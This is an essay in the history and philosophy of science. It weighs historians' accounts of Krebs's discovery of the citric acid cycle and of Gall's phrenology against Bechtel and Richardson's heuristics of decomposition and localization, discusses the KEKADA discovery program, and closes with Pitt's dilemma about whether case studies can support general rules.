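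Borrell dates the experiment with pigeon muscle and citrate to March 1937. If that were right, Krebs would have seen citrate's effect on respiration before he read Martius and Knoop, and their paper could hardly have started him looking for a cycle. Holmes's date is better because he took it from the notebooks.

Holmes counts no more than six weeks between Krebs's reading of the paper and his letter to *Nature*, although the dates Holmes gives make it slightly longer. Krebs had started on the intermediates four years and four months earlier, but he searched intensively for a cycle only in those last weeks. Comparing six weeks with four years exaggerates the contrast a little, since he spent about two of those years on amino acids. But he also worked on the problem for most of 1933 and for more than a year from early 1936, and apart from the first tests in Freiburg he was looking for other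 things.

### Whom Holmes corrects

Krebs wrote in 1970 that the discovery had been a very slow evolution, which for him began in 1932 and took five years. Holmes agrees that it was slow, but he finds in the notebooks several separate lines of work with different aims, rather than one continuous investigation. They look like a single development only to someone who knows where they ended up. Scientists often remember their work as more connected than it was, and Krebs was a more careful witness than many.

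Holmes corrects two colleagues of Krebs, Hans Kornberg and Derek Williamson, who wrote in a 1984 memoir for the Royal Society that biochemists had thought of pathways as linear or branched, and that Krebs's idea of a cycle was surprisingly new. The scheme of Thunberg, Knoop and Wieland is enough to refute their claim. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *urea cycle*, which describes a research project on the 1932 discovery, also notes that the idea of metabolic cycles had been around for some time. The older view is still easy to find in teaching material. For example, CliffsNotes' *Energy Production* tells students that the pathways known before the citric acid cycle all seemed to have a definite beginning and end, which overlooks Krebs's own urea cycle.

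Holmes had expected to find the source of Krebs's deep insight into cycles, but concluded that the insight came after Krebs had discovered the cycle. Krebs first wrote about the general significance of cycles in 1947. He was still working on the question in 1980, when a remark by the chemist Jack Baldwin at a tea party in Oxford led him to compare the energy yields. Oxidizing acetate through the cycle gives a net gain of ten energy-rich phosphate bonds as ATP, whereas the only plausible direct route would give at most six molecules of ATP. This is a good explanation of why cells have the cycle, but Krebs arrived at it forty-three years after he found the cycle.

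Holmes also concludes that it is generally unrealistic, or at least unrepresentative, to think of discovery in terms of eureka moments, or to compare scientific change to the sudden switch in how one sees an ambiguous picture. His evidence supports part of this, since other people contributed the idea of a closed circuit and both of the reaction sequences that make it up. But Krebs's view did change quickly in April 1937, when he read a few pages by someone else and a reaction he had dismissed as unimportant became half of the main route. That is fairly close to seeing the same picture differently. Holmes has shown that the insight was small and depended on other people's work, but he has not shown that there was no insight.

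### Bechtel's biochemists

Holmes's correction of Kornberg and Williamson doesn't apply to Bechtel, who had already read Holmes on this point. In *Building Interlevel Theories* (1986), Bechtel counts the citric acid cycle among the cyclic processes that biochemists discovered in the 1930s, but says in the same paragraph that cyclic ideas were older. He mentions Meyerhof's lactic acid cycle and, for Thunberg's cycle, refers readers to a chapter by Holmes in a volume that Bechtel edited.

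Bechtel's remark that cycles gained prominence in the 1930s, when biochemists recognized them as "a common mode of organization in the cell", is more doubtful. He cites Krebs's 1947 article for what the discoveries had in common, but Holmes's evidence suggests that Krebs, at least, did not think of cycles in this way until well after 1937. Still, Dorothy Needham published a paper called "Chemical Cycles in Muscle Contraction" in 1937, so Bechtel may be right about the field even though Krebs's case is poor evidence for it.

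Bechtel writes mainly about glycolysis and phosphate's role in it. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young found that yeast juice needs phosphate to keep fermenting, and that the phosphate ends up in a compound with sugar. The compound fermented very slowly in their preparations. Researchers at the time assumed that an intermediate must ferment as quickly as sugar, so Harden and Young left the compound out of the pathway. This was a mistake, because making the yeast extract had destroyed enzymes needed to ferment the compound. In 1914 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a pathway without phosphate, whose main intermediate, methylglyoxal, also failed to meet this requirement. Biochemists excused the failure as an artifact of the experiments and accepted the model for about twenty years.

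In 1933, Gustav Embden brought phosphate back into the account of sugar breakdown. He had noticed that working muscle releases phosphoric acid, and he proposed that the intermediates carry phosphate as they break down. Others had already isolated some of the crucial compounds without seeing where they belonged. Meyerhof, meanwhile, proposed that phosphate transfers energy from the breakdown of sugar to the muscle. When a critic complained that he discussed linked reactions without giving equations for them, Meyerhof replied that he was being vague on purpose because nobody yet knew enough to be specific.

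Bechtel sees this as a contrast between two strategies. Localizationist research divides the cell into separate enzyme processes and studies each one. Embden and Meyerhof were building models, proposing a scheme for the whole process to explain what muscle does and filling in the reactions later. Bechtel argues that neither strategy was enough alone, because localization supplied the facts but researchers could learn how the cell organizes its reactions only from the models.

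Krebs appears only in passing in this paper. *Discovering Complexity* likewise follows fermentation, rather than the citric acid cycle, all the way from a single part to an integrated system. Holmes's findings about Krebs therefore test Bechtel and Richardson's scheme on a neighbouring case, and any objection based on them is an inference from work with a different target.

### Did Krebs follow the strategy?

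In 1933 and again in 1936, Krebs tested possible reactions one at a time, hoping that they would add up to a pathway. *Decomposing complexity* describes this kind of decomposition as common among biochemists. Krebs's work involved less localization, since he asked which reactions took place in a slice of tissue and did not try to assign each one to a particular enzyme or structure.

Holmes gives a practical reason for this way of working. Warburg's methods made it quick and easy to test one substance after another, and Krebs did not know enough chemistry to do much else. With that training, he would probably have tested reactions separately whether or not he believed they were nearly independent in the cell. Bechtel and Richardson could still say that his behaviour fits their heuristic. But they want to know what drives scientific change, and here the equipment explains his behaviour at least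 as well as the heuristic does.

The heuristic does help explain one of Krebs's mistakes. In the autumn of 1936 he treated the formation of citric acid as a side reaction because it was too slow. His reasoning was close to the rule that misled Harden and Young. Bechtel points out that this rule seems entirely reasonable but can fail in a system that is more than a linear sequence. The same warning applies to Krebs's tissue slices, because a reaction's rate in an experiment depends on what else is present. In June 1937 he got a higher rate when he gave the tissue oxaloacetate without pyruvic acid. A researcher who assumes that the parts are independent will tend to take a low rate as a fact about the reaction itself.

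The order of events fits Bechtel and Richardson's account less well. On the route they call common, the integrated model comes last, but in this field the cyclic scheme came first, in the 1920s. Krebs tested parts of it in 1933, took up a linear scheme in 1936, and returned to a cycle in 1937. His linear scheme was in trouble by then, as Bechtel and Richardson would expect, but its failure made him more cautious, and he stopped proposing overall schemes rather than looking for a cycle. He returned to a cycle when he read about a reaction he hadn't known. Bechtel and Richardson claim only that their route is common, so Krebs's case does not refute them, but it is not an example of that route.

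Whether Krebs was aiming at integration depends on what the word means. Holmes says that Krebs was never interested in reactions for their own sake and always wanted to know how they worked together. In 1936 he hoped to connect the breakdown of carbohydrates with that of fats. But a connected pathway can still be linear, and nothing in Holmes's account suggests that Krebs was looking for an integrated system, in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, before April 1937. He came across one when Martius and Knoop supplied the missing reactions, and then he looked for it deliberately. The experiment of 7 June was a test of organization, since it measured how one intermediate affected the respiration of the whole tissue.

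This also counts, mildly, against generalizing from Embden and Meyerhof. Krebs tried building a model in 1936, but it was wrong. The organization became clear only after two chemists had identified a sequence of reactions. But Bechtel describes a similar discovery in the same paper, saying that the function of coenzymes in the cell was readily apparent once Warburg had found out how they react. The case of the citric acid cycle seems to have been more like that of the coenzymes than that of the phosphates, except that the old cyclic scheme had prepared Krebs to recognize what he saw.

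### Simulating the urea cycle

Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, who had introduced the idea of near-decomposability in his earlier work, thought that a general strategy could explain Krebs's work despite his frequent changes of direction, and they wrote a computer program called KEKADA to show it. Their first paper on the program, *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988, online 2018), says that Holmes's detailed study of the urea discovery made the project possible. They used Holmes's history as data and tried to state rules that would produce the same sequence of experiments.

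As Kulkarni and Simon (1990) explain in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, KEKADA keeps a set of hypotheses with a record of how well each has done, and chooses experiments to test them. Before each experiment, the program sets an expectation, for instance that liver tissue will produce urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. A person types in the results. If the result is 20, the program treats it as a surprise, stops what it was doing and investigates.

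KEKADA has several strategies for investigating a surprising effect. It can change the apparatus to try to make the effect larger, test related substances to see how general it is, or leave out ingredients one at a time to find the necessary ones. It can also look for a connection with other anomalies. If the process is known to have several stages, it can test whether one of them is behaving unexpectedly, a strategy called divide and conquer that is close to decomposition. Of KEKADA's 43 heuristics, 28 apply to any science and 15 belong to a field such as biochemistry. None is specific to a single problem, and the program used 31 of them on more than one task.

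Kulkarni and Simon describe in detail how the program repeated Krebs's discovery of glutamine synthesis, which dates from his 1933 work on amino acids. The program starts with the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. It fails to magnify the effect, then tests other amino acids and finds that they also produce ammonia. It concludes that kidney tissue removes the amino group from amino acids in general, and experiments with alanine support the hypothesis that it does so by oxidation. One amino acid, glutamic acid, yields less ammonia than expected. The program adds arsenite, an inhibitor, to block a possible side reaction, but the yield of ammonia rises, which is another surprising result. It first tests whether this is common to a larger class of acids, but aspartic acid and others do not behave this way. It then tests whether ammonia is reacting with something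 in the mixture, combines ammonia with glutamic acid, and gets glutamine.

The program also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol, and the fact that changing the current in one coil produces a current in another. Kulkarni and Simon report that its behaviour matches that of scientists "very well" and that it is a good model of the heuristics Krebs used. Their result suggests that a detailed history can still leave room for general rules. Krebs's path from day to day was irregular, but a few simple rules applied to a series of surprises can produce such a path.

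The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Kulkarni and Simon extracted the strategies from records of what scientists did, and a program that contains rules taken from Krebs's work ought to behave rather like Krebs. The rediscoveries in chemistry and physics are better evidence that the rules are general, although someone still had to choose the starting surprise and the background knowledge. Kulkarni and Simon found that scientists use many heuristics that KEKADA lacks, and they acknowledge that in its present form it "would not be a good experimental scientist".

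KEKADA gives only modest support to Bechtel and Richardson's specific account. It suggests, as they believe, that heuristics of some kind can describe a real investigation. But divide and conquer is only one of its strategies, and it plays no part in the glutamine run as Kulkarni and Simon describe it. That run is guided mostly by surprising results. The program also includes a version of the rule about rates. When the hypothesis is that A turns into B and B into C, the program checks whether B produces C at least as fast as A does, and if not, it counts the result against the hypothesis. Kulkarni and Simon label this a rule of early twentieth-century biochemistry and treat the result as inconclusive, which is more careful than Harden and Young were.

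Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May later built a different model of the urea discovery. They were rather critical of KEKADA, and Simon wrote a defence. Graßhoff's project worked from a new edition of the complete notebooks of both Krebs and Henseleit, and used its simulation to study the design of experiments, the role of the instruments, and how the two men found and corrected their mistakes. In *The discovery of the urea cycle*, Graßhoff (1998) still treats the formation of theories as a clear case of creative problem solving, so he and Simon disagreed more about the model than about this general approach. He and May concluded that scientists in different fields use different methods but share some general rules for forming models and judging causal hypotheses.

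The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *computational history science* says that Holmes, Simon and Graßhoff investigated the urea cycle independently. This overstates Simon's independence, since he and Kulkarni relied on Holmes for the history. If the output of their program, KEKADA, matches Holmes's account of what Krebs did, the match does not confirm that account. Graßhoff's return to the notebooks is a better check on it.

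Kulkarni and Simon do not report reproducing the discovery of the citric acid cycle, which would be a harder test of their program, KEKADA. The program discards its earlier goals after a surprising result, whereas Krebs often returned to problems he had abandoned, as he did with citric acid. KEKADA also gets new knowledge mainly from its own experiments, but Krebs found the decisive piece of information in the library in April 1937.

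## Historians on what the dispute over phrenology was about

Franz Joseph Gall's doctrine that the brain is a collection of separate organs drew attention well beyond science, whereas hardly anyone outside biochemistry had a stake in how Krebs's experiments turned out. An emperor banned Gall's lectures on the doctrine, artists sold snuffboxes decorated with his marked skulls, and a generation later British reformers used a version of it to argue about schools and prisons. Philosophers have mostly asked what was wrong with the doctrine, while historians have asked why people adopted or opposed it. Many of these historians practise contextual history, which explains scientific positions partly by institutions, politics, religion and social interests.

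### Twenty-seven organs

Zawidzki and Bechtel give the philosophers' account of phrenology in their essay on Gall's legacy. Gall identified 27 faculties, among them memory for words, love of offspring, cunning and poetic talent, and assigned each its own organ on the surface of the brain. He assumed that a stronger faculty has a larger organ, and that the skull fits the brain so closely that a bump or hollow shows the size of the organ beneath it.

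Given these assumptions, Zawidzki and Bechtel think it was reasonable for Gall to look for correlations between skulls and talents. They fault his evidence, because he concentrated on people who had both a striking gift or deficit and a matching bump or hollow. But they consider his general idea, that different parts of the brain do different mental work, important and think later neuroscientists were right to keep it. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, Gall's scheme is a simple localization. His main opponent in *Discovering Complexity* is Pierre Flourens, who cut away parts of animals' brains and found that the mental powers declined together.

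As a summary of the doctrine this is fair. What it leaves out is mostly the question that Gall was trying to answer.

### Gall's question

Robert Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century* (1970), begins his history of localization with Gall while granting that phrenology is nonsense. As a boy, Gall noticed that schoolmates who learned easily by heart had large, prominent eyes, and he noticed it again at university. He guessed that other talents might have outward signs too. He brought in the brain only later, as a medical student. His teachers said a lot about the functions of the muscles and the viscera but nothing about those of the parts of the brain, and it occurred to him that heads might differ in shape because brains do.

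Young objects that this procedure suggested a hypothesis but gave Gall no way to test it. He "could find supporting observations, but he could not falsify it". Van Wyhe (2002) reports in *The authority of human nature* that Gall looked for the skulls of people known for bravery, cunning or cold-blooded murder, and by 1802 had three hundred human skulls and 120 plaster casts. Someone who searches murderers' skulls for an organ of murder will probably find a prominence that several of them share, and has no particular reason to count the peaceable people who also have it. Gall kept gathering confirmations for the rest of his life and, according to van Wyhe, never changed the system substantially after the 1790s.

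So far Young supports Zawidzki and Bechtel. But he also explains why Gall's list, which includes an organ for poetry but none for judgement, looks so odd to a modern reader. The followers of Locke and Condillac derived the whole mind from sensation and divided it into general operations such as attention, comparison and desire. Gall did not deny that these exist, but he objected that everybody has them, so they cannot explain why one person has a talent for music and another for mechanics, or why species behave so differently. He wrote that all bodies have weight and extension, but not all are gold or copper, and a naturalist who knew only the general properties would never learn what distinguishes one body from another. Gall wanted faculties that vary in proportion, so that the variation would explain the differences between people and between species.

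Young calls this a biological conception of psychology, though one that predates the theory of evolution. It means that Gall was dividing up character, rather than giving a poor answer to the question cognitive scientists ask now, which is roughly how a brain recognizes a face or understands a sentence. Zawidzki and Bechtel come close to saying this when they borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's distinction between vertical faculties, which each handle one kind of content, and horizontal ones such as short-term memory, which work across many kinds. Gall's faculties are vertical. But Zawidzki and Bechtel present the difference as one between two theories of the mind, while Young's evidence suggests that it began as a difference about what needed explaining.

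Young argues that saying a woman loves her children very much because a large organ gives her a strong faculty of "love of offspring" explains no more than Molière's physician did when he said that opium produces sleep because of its soporific tendency. Gall had named the behaviour and then treated the name as its cause. The fault lay in how he divided the mind into faculties, so better evidence from skulls would not have corrected it.

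Young and van Wyhe also make Gall look less isolated than Zawidzki and Bechtel do. Zawidzki and Bechtel call his localization radical because Albrecht von Haller's view that the brain acts as a whole still dominated. Van Wyhe agrees that it did, but in Vienna in 1784, a year before Gall took his degree there, the physiologist Georg Prochaska had written that different parts of the brain probably serve different faculties, and that nobody could yet say which. Viennese doctors were already calling such hypothetical parts "organs". Gall's new claim was that he could find out by observation which part served which faculty.

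### From organology to a movement

Gall called his doctrine *Schädellehre* (doctrine of the skull), *Organologie*, and later the physiology of the brain. He disliked the word "phrenology", which the English physician Thomas Forster coined for the system in 1815 and which came into general use in the 1820s. The University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh* makes the common mistake of crediting the word to Gall's assistant Johann Spurzheim, as do Zawidzki and Bechtel, who date it to 1818. Zawidzki and Bechtel also treat organology and phrenology as two names for one thing. The map of functions that they print as Gall's comes from a book by Spurzheim dated 1834, six years after Gall died.

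Van Wyhe calls the histories of Gall and of phrenology "two different books". Shortland (1984), in *The Body in Question*, likewise distinguishes organology from phrenology, and both from the older art of reading character in faces. The doctrines differed in how they named the faculties. Gall usually gave a faculty several names to show that he understood it only roughly, whereas Spurzheim and the phrenologists settled on one name each, which Gall thought claimed too much certainty. Spurzheim also lengthened the list of faculties. There were differences in how people used the doctrine too. Gall founded no society, and according to the University of Edinburgh's account, the two men parted in 1813 because Spurzheim wanted to apply their knowledge to social and penal reform.

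Spurzheim's lectures in Edinburgh converted George Combe, who became phrenology's chief promoter in Britain and published *The Constitution of Man* in 1828. *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind* (Davie, 2015) describes the part Combe and his allies played in arguments over the "social question". Roger Cooter has made the fullest case for phrenology as a popular movement of this kind. In *Phrenology and British alienists, c. 1825-1845*, on the doctors who treated the insane, he proposed to show how phrenology carried social, political and moral ideas to the British middle and working classes. He did so in *The Cultural Meaning of Popular Science* (1984), which follows the doctrine from Combe to radicals and socialists and lists 212 people who lectured on it in Britain up to about 1860.

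The membership of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society, founded in 1820, fits Cooter's picture. *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002) gives a total of more than 600 members, about 100 of them from the medical profession. Most members, then, would not have done research on the brain.

Van Wyhe objects that Cooter reads the movement's politics back into its founder. Cooter saw Gall's system as almost a synonym for dissent, relying on the story that Vienna had banished him. Emperor Franz II did ban Gall's lectures in December 1801, in a decree that mentioned the excitement they caused, the ladies in the audience and the danger of materialism. But Gall stayed in Vienna until March 1805, when he left to visit his elderly father and lecture for a few months, intending to return. British phrenologists, Combe in particular, turned this into an expulsion because they wanted a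 history of persecution. Gall had in fact benefited from the authorities. Vienna's minister of police helped him obtain criminals' skulls, and on his tour he lectured to most of Europe's monarchs. The ban also helped him, since the number of pamphlets about him doubled in 1802 and again in each of the next two years.

This refutes the picture of Gall as an exile. Van Wyhe also concludes that Gall never really aimed to impart science, and that his system served to win him a place among the learned elite. That conclusion is harder to accept, because a man can want to be admired for a theory and also want it to be true, and Gall spent much of his income on enlarging his collection long after he was famous. His biographers Stanley Finger and Paul Eling take him at his word in another disputed matter, concluding that he sincerely believed in God as creator and kept metaphysics out of his science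 because he thought the two should be separate.

The distinction between Gall and the movement helps Bechtel and Richardson more than it hurts them. The travelling lecturers and prison reformers have little to do with how anyone found a function for a part of the brain, so a philosopher who treats Gall's own work of the 1790s as the episode can leave them out. Leaving them out becomes a problem when the philosopher tries to explain why the doctrine failed, because by then most of the people arguing about it were arguing about Combe's version.

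### The Edinburgh exchange

In 1975 the journal *Annals of Science* published a debate about that argument. Geoffrey Cantor had written a history of the phrenology dispute in Edinburgh, and Steven Shapin (1975), in *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh*, responded with a different explanation, presenting the dispute as a case study in the sociology of ideas. He argued against historians who assume that knowledge is autonomous, meaning that ideas develop by their own logic and society at most helps or hinders them. Shapin asked what the ideas did for the people who held them. Phrenology appealed to a rising middle class because it supported their calls to reform education and the treatment of criminals, and because it gave them a claim to social position. On this view, the dispute over the brain took the course it did because it was also a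 conflict between social groups.

In *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*, Cantor (1975) accepted many aspects of Shapin's historical thesis but disputed parts of the account and the assumptions behind the sociological programme. He also rejected Shapin's claim to have explained the debate in social terms.

A reader can accept much of a history and still reject its explanation. Suppose that phrenologists in Edinburgh did tend to come from one class and their critics from another. That would tell us who believed what, but not why reformers needed this doctrine, when they could have argued for better schools without any theory of the brain, or why their critics raised the particular objections they did. An account that answered those questions would explain the debate.

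Shapin answered Cantor mainly by continuing to write such history. His *Homo phrenologicus* (1979) took what he called anthropological perspectives on phrenology. A later essay, *History of Science and its Sociological Reconstructions*, replaces the word "Rational" in Lakatos's title with "Sociological". It opens with the remark that one can either debate whether a historical sociology of scientific knowledge is possible "or one can do it". Shapin was praising the physician Ludwik Fleck, who had chosen to do it. The remark is a good reply to critics who say that such a history cannot be written, but a weaker one to Cantor, who complained partly that a particular attempt had not succeeded.

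The philosopher William Hamilton is a useful test case because he was one of phrenology's most formidable critics in Edinburgh and recorded his reasons. He attacked the doctrine before the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1825 and 1826. Van Wyhe, in *Hamilton on Phrenology*, denies that class conflict explains these attacks. Hamilton was a Whig who had lost the chair of moral philosophy to a Tory in 1820, so he was hardly a secure member of the establishment. Van Wyhe thinks Hamilton wanted to raise his own standing, and notes that in 1836 he beat several rivals, including Combe, to the chair of logic. This explanation is still social, but it concerns one man's career rather than class conflict. It is also rather weak, since winning a chair ten years later does not show that Hamilton had attacked phrenology in order to win one.

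Whatever his motives, Hamilton had noticed the same weakness that Young described much later. He said that individual heads could settle nothing, because there was no standard for measuring an organ, descriptions of character were vague, and phrenologists could always blame a bad match on the person's temperament or activity. He therefore looked for general claims that could turn out false. Gall had put the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and said that the cerebellum was much smaller in females in proportion to the rest of the brain. Hamilton reported weighing over 1,000 brains from more than 50 species and finding no species in which this was true. In humans, he put the ratio of the cerebellum to the brain proper at 1 to 7 in women and 1 to 8 in men, which made the cerebellum proportionally larger in women.

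Hamilton's second, simpler test concerned the frontal sinuses, hollow spaces in the bone of the forehead whose depth nobody can judge from outside. Spurzheim had written that they occur only in the old or after chronic insanity, but Hamilton inspected several hundred skulls and found them in every one. Sixteen of the phrenologists' organs, nearly half, lay over this region. For years phrenologists had reported a perfect agreement between foreheads and characters there, even though the outside of the bone in that region is no guide to the brain.

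Hamilton was not neutral. A Tory magazine reported with approval that he had shown phrenology to lead to fatalism, materialism and atheism. His own theory that the cerebellum is the organ of nutrition was no better than Gall's. But anyone could check his claims about the sinuses by sawing open a skull.

### What divided Gall and Flourens

Flourens, perpetual secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, was a different kind of opponent. He had been experimenting on brains for about two decades by the 1840s, when he set out his case at length in *Phrenology Examined*. He did not object to localization as such, and he divided the whole brain into four organs himself. He reported that an animal lost coordinated movement without its cerebellum and sight without its tubercula quadrigemina, small swellings on the brainstem. Without its medulla oblongata, it stopped breathing and died. It lost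 its intelligence only when he removed the hemispheres. He also credited Gall with understanding better than any predecessor how important it was that the mind depends on the brain alone.

Zawidzki and Bechtel describe Flourens as an overt dualist who denied that knowledge of the brain could help explain mental activity. They are right about his dualism, since he dedicated the book to the memory of Descartes. But their claim about the brain is too strong, because he had used a scalpel to find out which part of it intelligence depends on.

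The disagreement was therefore about the hemispheres. Flourens found that he could cut a considerable slice from the front, back, top or side without destroying intelligence. As he cut further, intelligence gradually weakened and then vanished. All the faculties were lost together, so he concluded that the hemispheres work as a single organ. Later experimenters, using lesions and electrical stimulation, found that different areas of the hemispheres' surface have different functions. Flourens had successfully divided the brain into parts with different functions, but he too was wrong about the hemispheres, which he treated as a single part.

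Flourens's experiments occupy only a few pages of his chapters on Gall's doctrine and faculties. Much more of the argument concerns what a faculty is. Gall held that each faculty has its own perception, memory and judgement. Flourens objected that this makes twenty-seven memories and twenty-seven judgements, with no one they belong to. He thought memory and judgement were ways in which a single understanding operates. He also anticipated Young's charge of circularity, writing that "your faculty is only a word,—it is the name of the fact". This objection is strong, though Flourens's single understanding does not explain much either.

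Flourens's opposition rested on his belief in the unity of the self. He thought that everyone is directly aware of being one and of being free, and asked how Gall could prove anything against consciousness. Gall had defined the will as the result of several faculties acting together. Flourens replied that free will is either a power or nothing, and that a philosophy that denies it attacks morality. He wrote that experiment refutes Gall's physiology and that consciousness refutes his psychology. By the 1840s, then, he could have rejected Gall's 27 faculties without doing any experiments on the brain. But a book written twenty years after his experiments cannot establish whether the same convictions had shaped them.

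Gall and Flourens also differed in method, which mattered because an experimenter who removes part of a brain can get an unwelcome result in a way that a collector of skulls cannot. They differed in standing as well. Gall had failed to enter the Academy in 1821 despite the support of the zoologist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, and *Gall, Franz Joseph*, a biographical article, records heavy criticism of him for charging admission to scientific demonstrations. Standing helps to explain whose verdict Paris listened to, but on the evidence of Flourens's own book, the verdict was chiefly about whether the mind has parts at all.

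### Two errors about dates

Phrenology predates Broca's work on speech, though one textbook caption presents it as a result of that work. Gall was lecturing in Vienna by 1796, published a first description of his system in 1798, and had been dead for 33 years when Broca announced his findings in 1861. If either influenced the other, phrenology influenced Broca. Harrington (2009), in *The Brain and the Behavioral Sciences*, describes Broca as persuading his colleagues that at least one of the phrenological faculties, articulate language, did have a definite seat.

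The other error in this story is that Napoleon has the Academy commission Flourens to test Gall's claims, which Flourens then refutes. Flourens was born in 1794, and his experiments on the brain date from the 1820s, after Napoleon had lost his throne. Under Napoleon, Gall submitted a memoir to the first class of the Institute, which had replaced the old Academy, and the anatomist Georges Cuvier reported on it for a committee in 1808. *Gall, Franz Joseph* says that the Institute rejected Gall's doctrines that year and that Napoleon took steps to limit his influence in Paris.

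Even this gives the report too large a role. According to Flourens, neither the memoir nor Cuvier's report contains a word about the special organs. They deal with ordinary anatomy, such as whether the nerves run up towards the brain or down from it and whether the grey matter produces the white, and the answers would not make Gall's doctrine any more or less true. Flourens is a good witness here, since he would have had good reason to cite an official condemnation of the organs if Cuvier had written one. The popular story combines a committee that examined Gall's anatomy and an experimenter who came along more than a decade later into a single decisive test, ordered from above, that never took place.

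### Being wrong and being disbelieved

None of these historians was writing against Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity*. Young, Shapin, Cantor and Cooter all published before it appeared, and van Wyhe criticizes other historians. But an objection to the book can be inferred from their work. Roughly, if people accepted phrenology because it suited reformers, and rejected it because it offended the pious or threatened the establishment, then perhaps Gall's error had little to do with a mistaken decomposition.

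This does not follow as it stands. The motives of phrenology's critics in Edinburgh have no bearing on whether the brain contains an organ of veneration. People can hold true beliefs as well as false ones for social reasons, so a social explanation of Gall's beliefs cannot by itself show whether they were true.

Only some of Gall's errors concern decomposition, though. He measured the brain by the skull, which is a poor guide to it. He also assumed that a larger area was a more capable one, which is not necessarily true, and he chose his cases badly. If he had corrected all of this, he would still have been left with a mistaken decomposition, a list of everyday traits that each had their own organ, with no account of how the organ produced the trait. Even so, Young points out that later researchers have investigated and tried to localize maternal behaviour, verbal memory, the sense of locality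 and numerical ability, all of which are versions of items on Gall's list.

People disbelieved Gall for various reasons. In his decree, Franz II expressed concern about religion and morals. Charles Meigs, the Philadelphia doctor who translated Flourens in 1846, wrote that if phrenology was unsound, no phrenologist was fit to be a juror, judge or legislator, since he would have the wrong idea of free will. Hamilton based his objection on the sinuses, and concern for his career may also have influenced him. Flourens relied on his experiments and on Descartes's philosophy. Some of these reasons were good, and one or two identified real faults in the faculties Gall proposed, but together they do not show a scientific community testing a simple localization and learning from its failure.

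The history does count against the advice to start with a simple hypothesis, because that advice depends on someone learning from the hypothesis's failure. Gall started with a simple hypothesis about each faculty, but he learned nothing from its failure because his method hid it from him. Others, such as Hamilton and Flourens, could see the failure but did not respond by dividing the faculties more finely and looking for a better set of parts. Harrington writes that opinion had been solidly against localization for almost two generations when Broca took it up.

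Harrington wants a contextual reading of Broca's success, but she is closer to the philosophers than this might suggest. She sums up Gall's influence in two principles that are very nearly decomposition and localization. The first is that knowing the mind means breaking it into functional building blocks, and the second is that tying a piece of mind to a piece of brain claims it for science. She adds that researchers did not have to take this approach, and that evolutionary biologists chose another.

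## Whether case histories can support general rules

Even if historians settled every dispute about Gall and Krebs, and *Discovering Complexity* reported all its episodes correctly, some philosophers would still doubt that the book had shown anything general about how scientists work. Pitt (2001) argues in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* that even very good case studies do no philosophical work and are at best heuristics.

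### Pitt's dilemma

A philosopher who starts with a thesis will look for a case that illustrates it, and her readers cannot tell whether she has distorted the history to fit it. If she starts with a case instead, she cannot reach a general claim, because it is unreasonable to generalize from one case, or even two or three.

It is possible to work out how little a few cases can show, even in ideal conditions. Suppose someone draws $n$ episodes at random from a large collection, and every one of them fits a certain rule. If the rule holds in a proportion $p$ of the whole collection, the chance of this result is $p^n$. Ruling out the values of $p$ that make the chance smaller than 5% leaves

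$$p \ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

One fitting episode is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rule holds at least 5% of the time. Three fitting episodes raise that minimum to 37%, and ten raise it to 74%. These figures are too high because philosophers do not draw their episodes at random.

Pitt thinks the trouble starts earlier, because nobody has criteria for what counts as a case. He lists sixteen contexts in which a historian could place Galileo, among them the Medici court, the Counter-Reformation and the struggle to support his family. Gall can also be placed in different contexts. A historian who places him among the critics of Locke and Condillac will find an episode about how to divide up the mind, and one who begins with the emperor's decree will find an episode about religion and public order. Pitt advises following a "problematic", a set of concerns shared by a group of investigators,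 from its origin to its end. But he believes that the concepts change along the way, as the concept of observation has. Galileo looked at Jupiter's moons through a telescope, whereas a modern observation of the moon Io may be a picture computers assembled from a probe's signals. Pitt concludes that all the concepts we use to discuss science are in constant flux, and that we can therefore learn little from the past about our present concerns.

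This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. His evidence for constant flux is mainly the history of observation and Peter Galison's work on twentieth-century experiments. If two or three cases cannot support a generalization, his claim of constant flux is unsupported too. Observation may well have changed as much as he says without any similar change in what it means to remove part of a brain and look for a deficit.

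Another problem, which more cases would not solve, is that the description of a case may already contain the thesis the case is meant to support. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast can ferment sugar without living cells, and he called the active agent zymase. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, he assigned a whole process to one part. One could also say that he showed fermentation doesn't require life and left open how many agents are involved. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first makes the later discovery of a series of enzymes look like the failure of a simple localization. Dimitrakos, in *Kuhn’s Philosophy of History of Science and the Defense of Scientific Rationality*, treats Kuhn's charge of circularity against Lakatos as an early version of Pitt's dilemma, and the worry about zymase is similar.

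### Settling for regional rules

Richard Burian replied to Pitt in the same issue with *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*. He agrees that there is no single scientific method, and thinks the dilemma should trouble only people who are looking for such a method. He recommends studying cases in groups, either longitudinal ones that follow one problem over time or comparative ones that set different laboratories or disciplines side by side. These studies produce "regional" standards, which apply to some part of science and may still be wrong.

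Grouping cases works fairly well for early twentieth-century biochemistry. Harden and Young's mistake about phosphate and Krebs's about citric acid came from different laboratories working on different pathways, and together they support a modest warning against inferring a reaction's role from its rate in a damaged or incomplete system. The comparison gives less support to the supposed progression from simple to complex to integrated models, since fermentation fits it but the citric acid cycle does not. Grouping the cases therefore supports one lesson and weakens another, which is more than Pitt thought cases could do.

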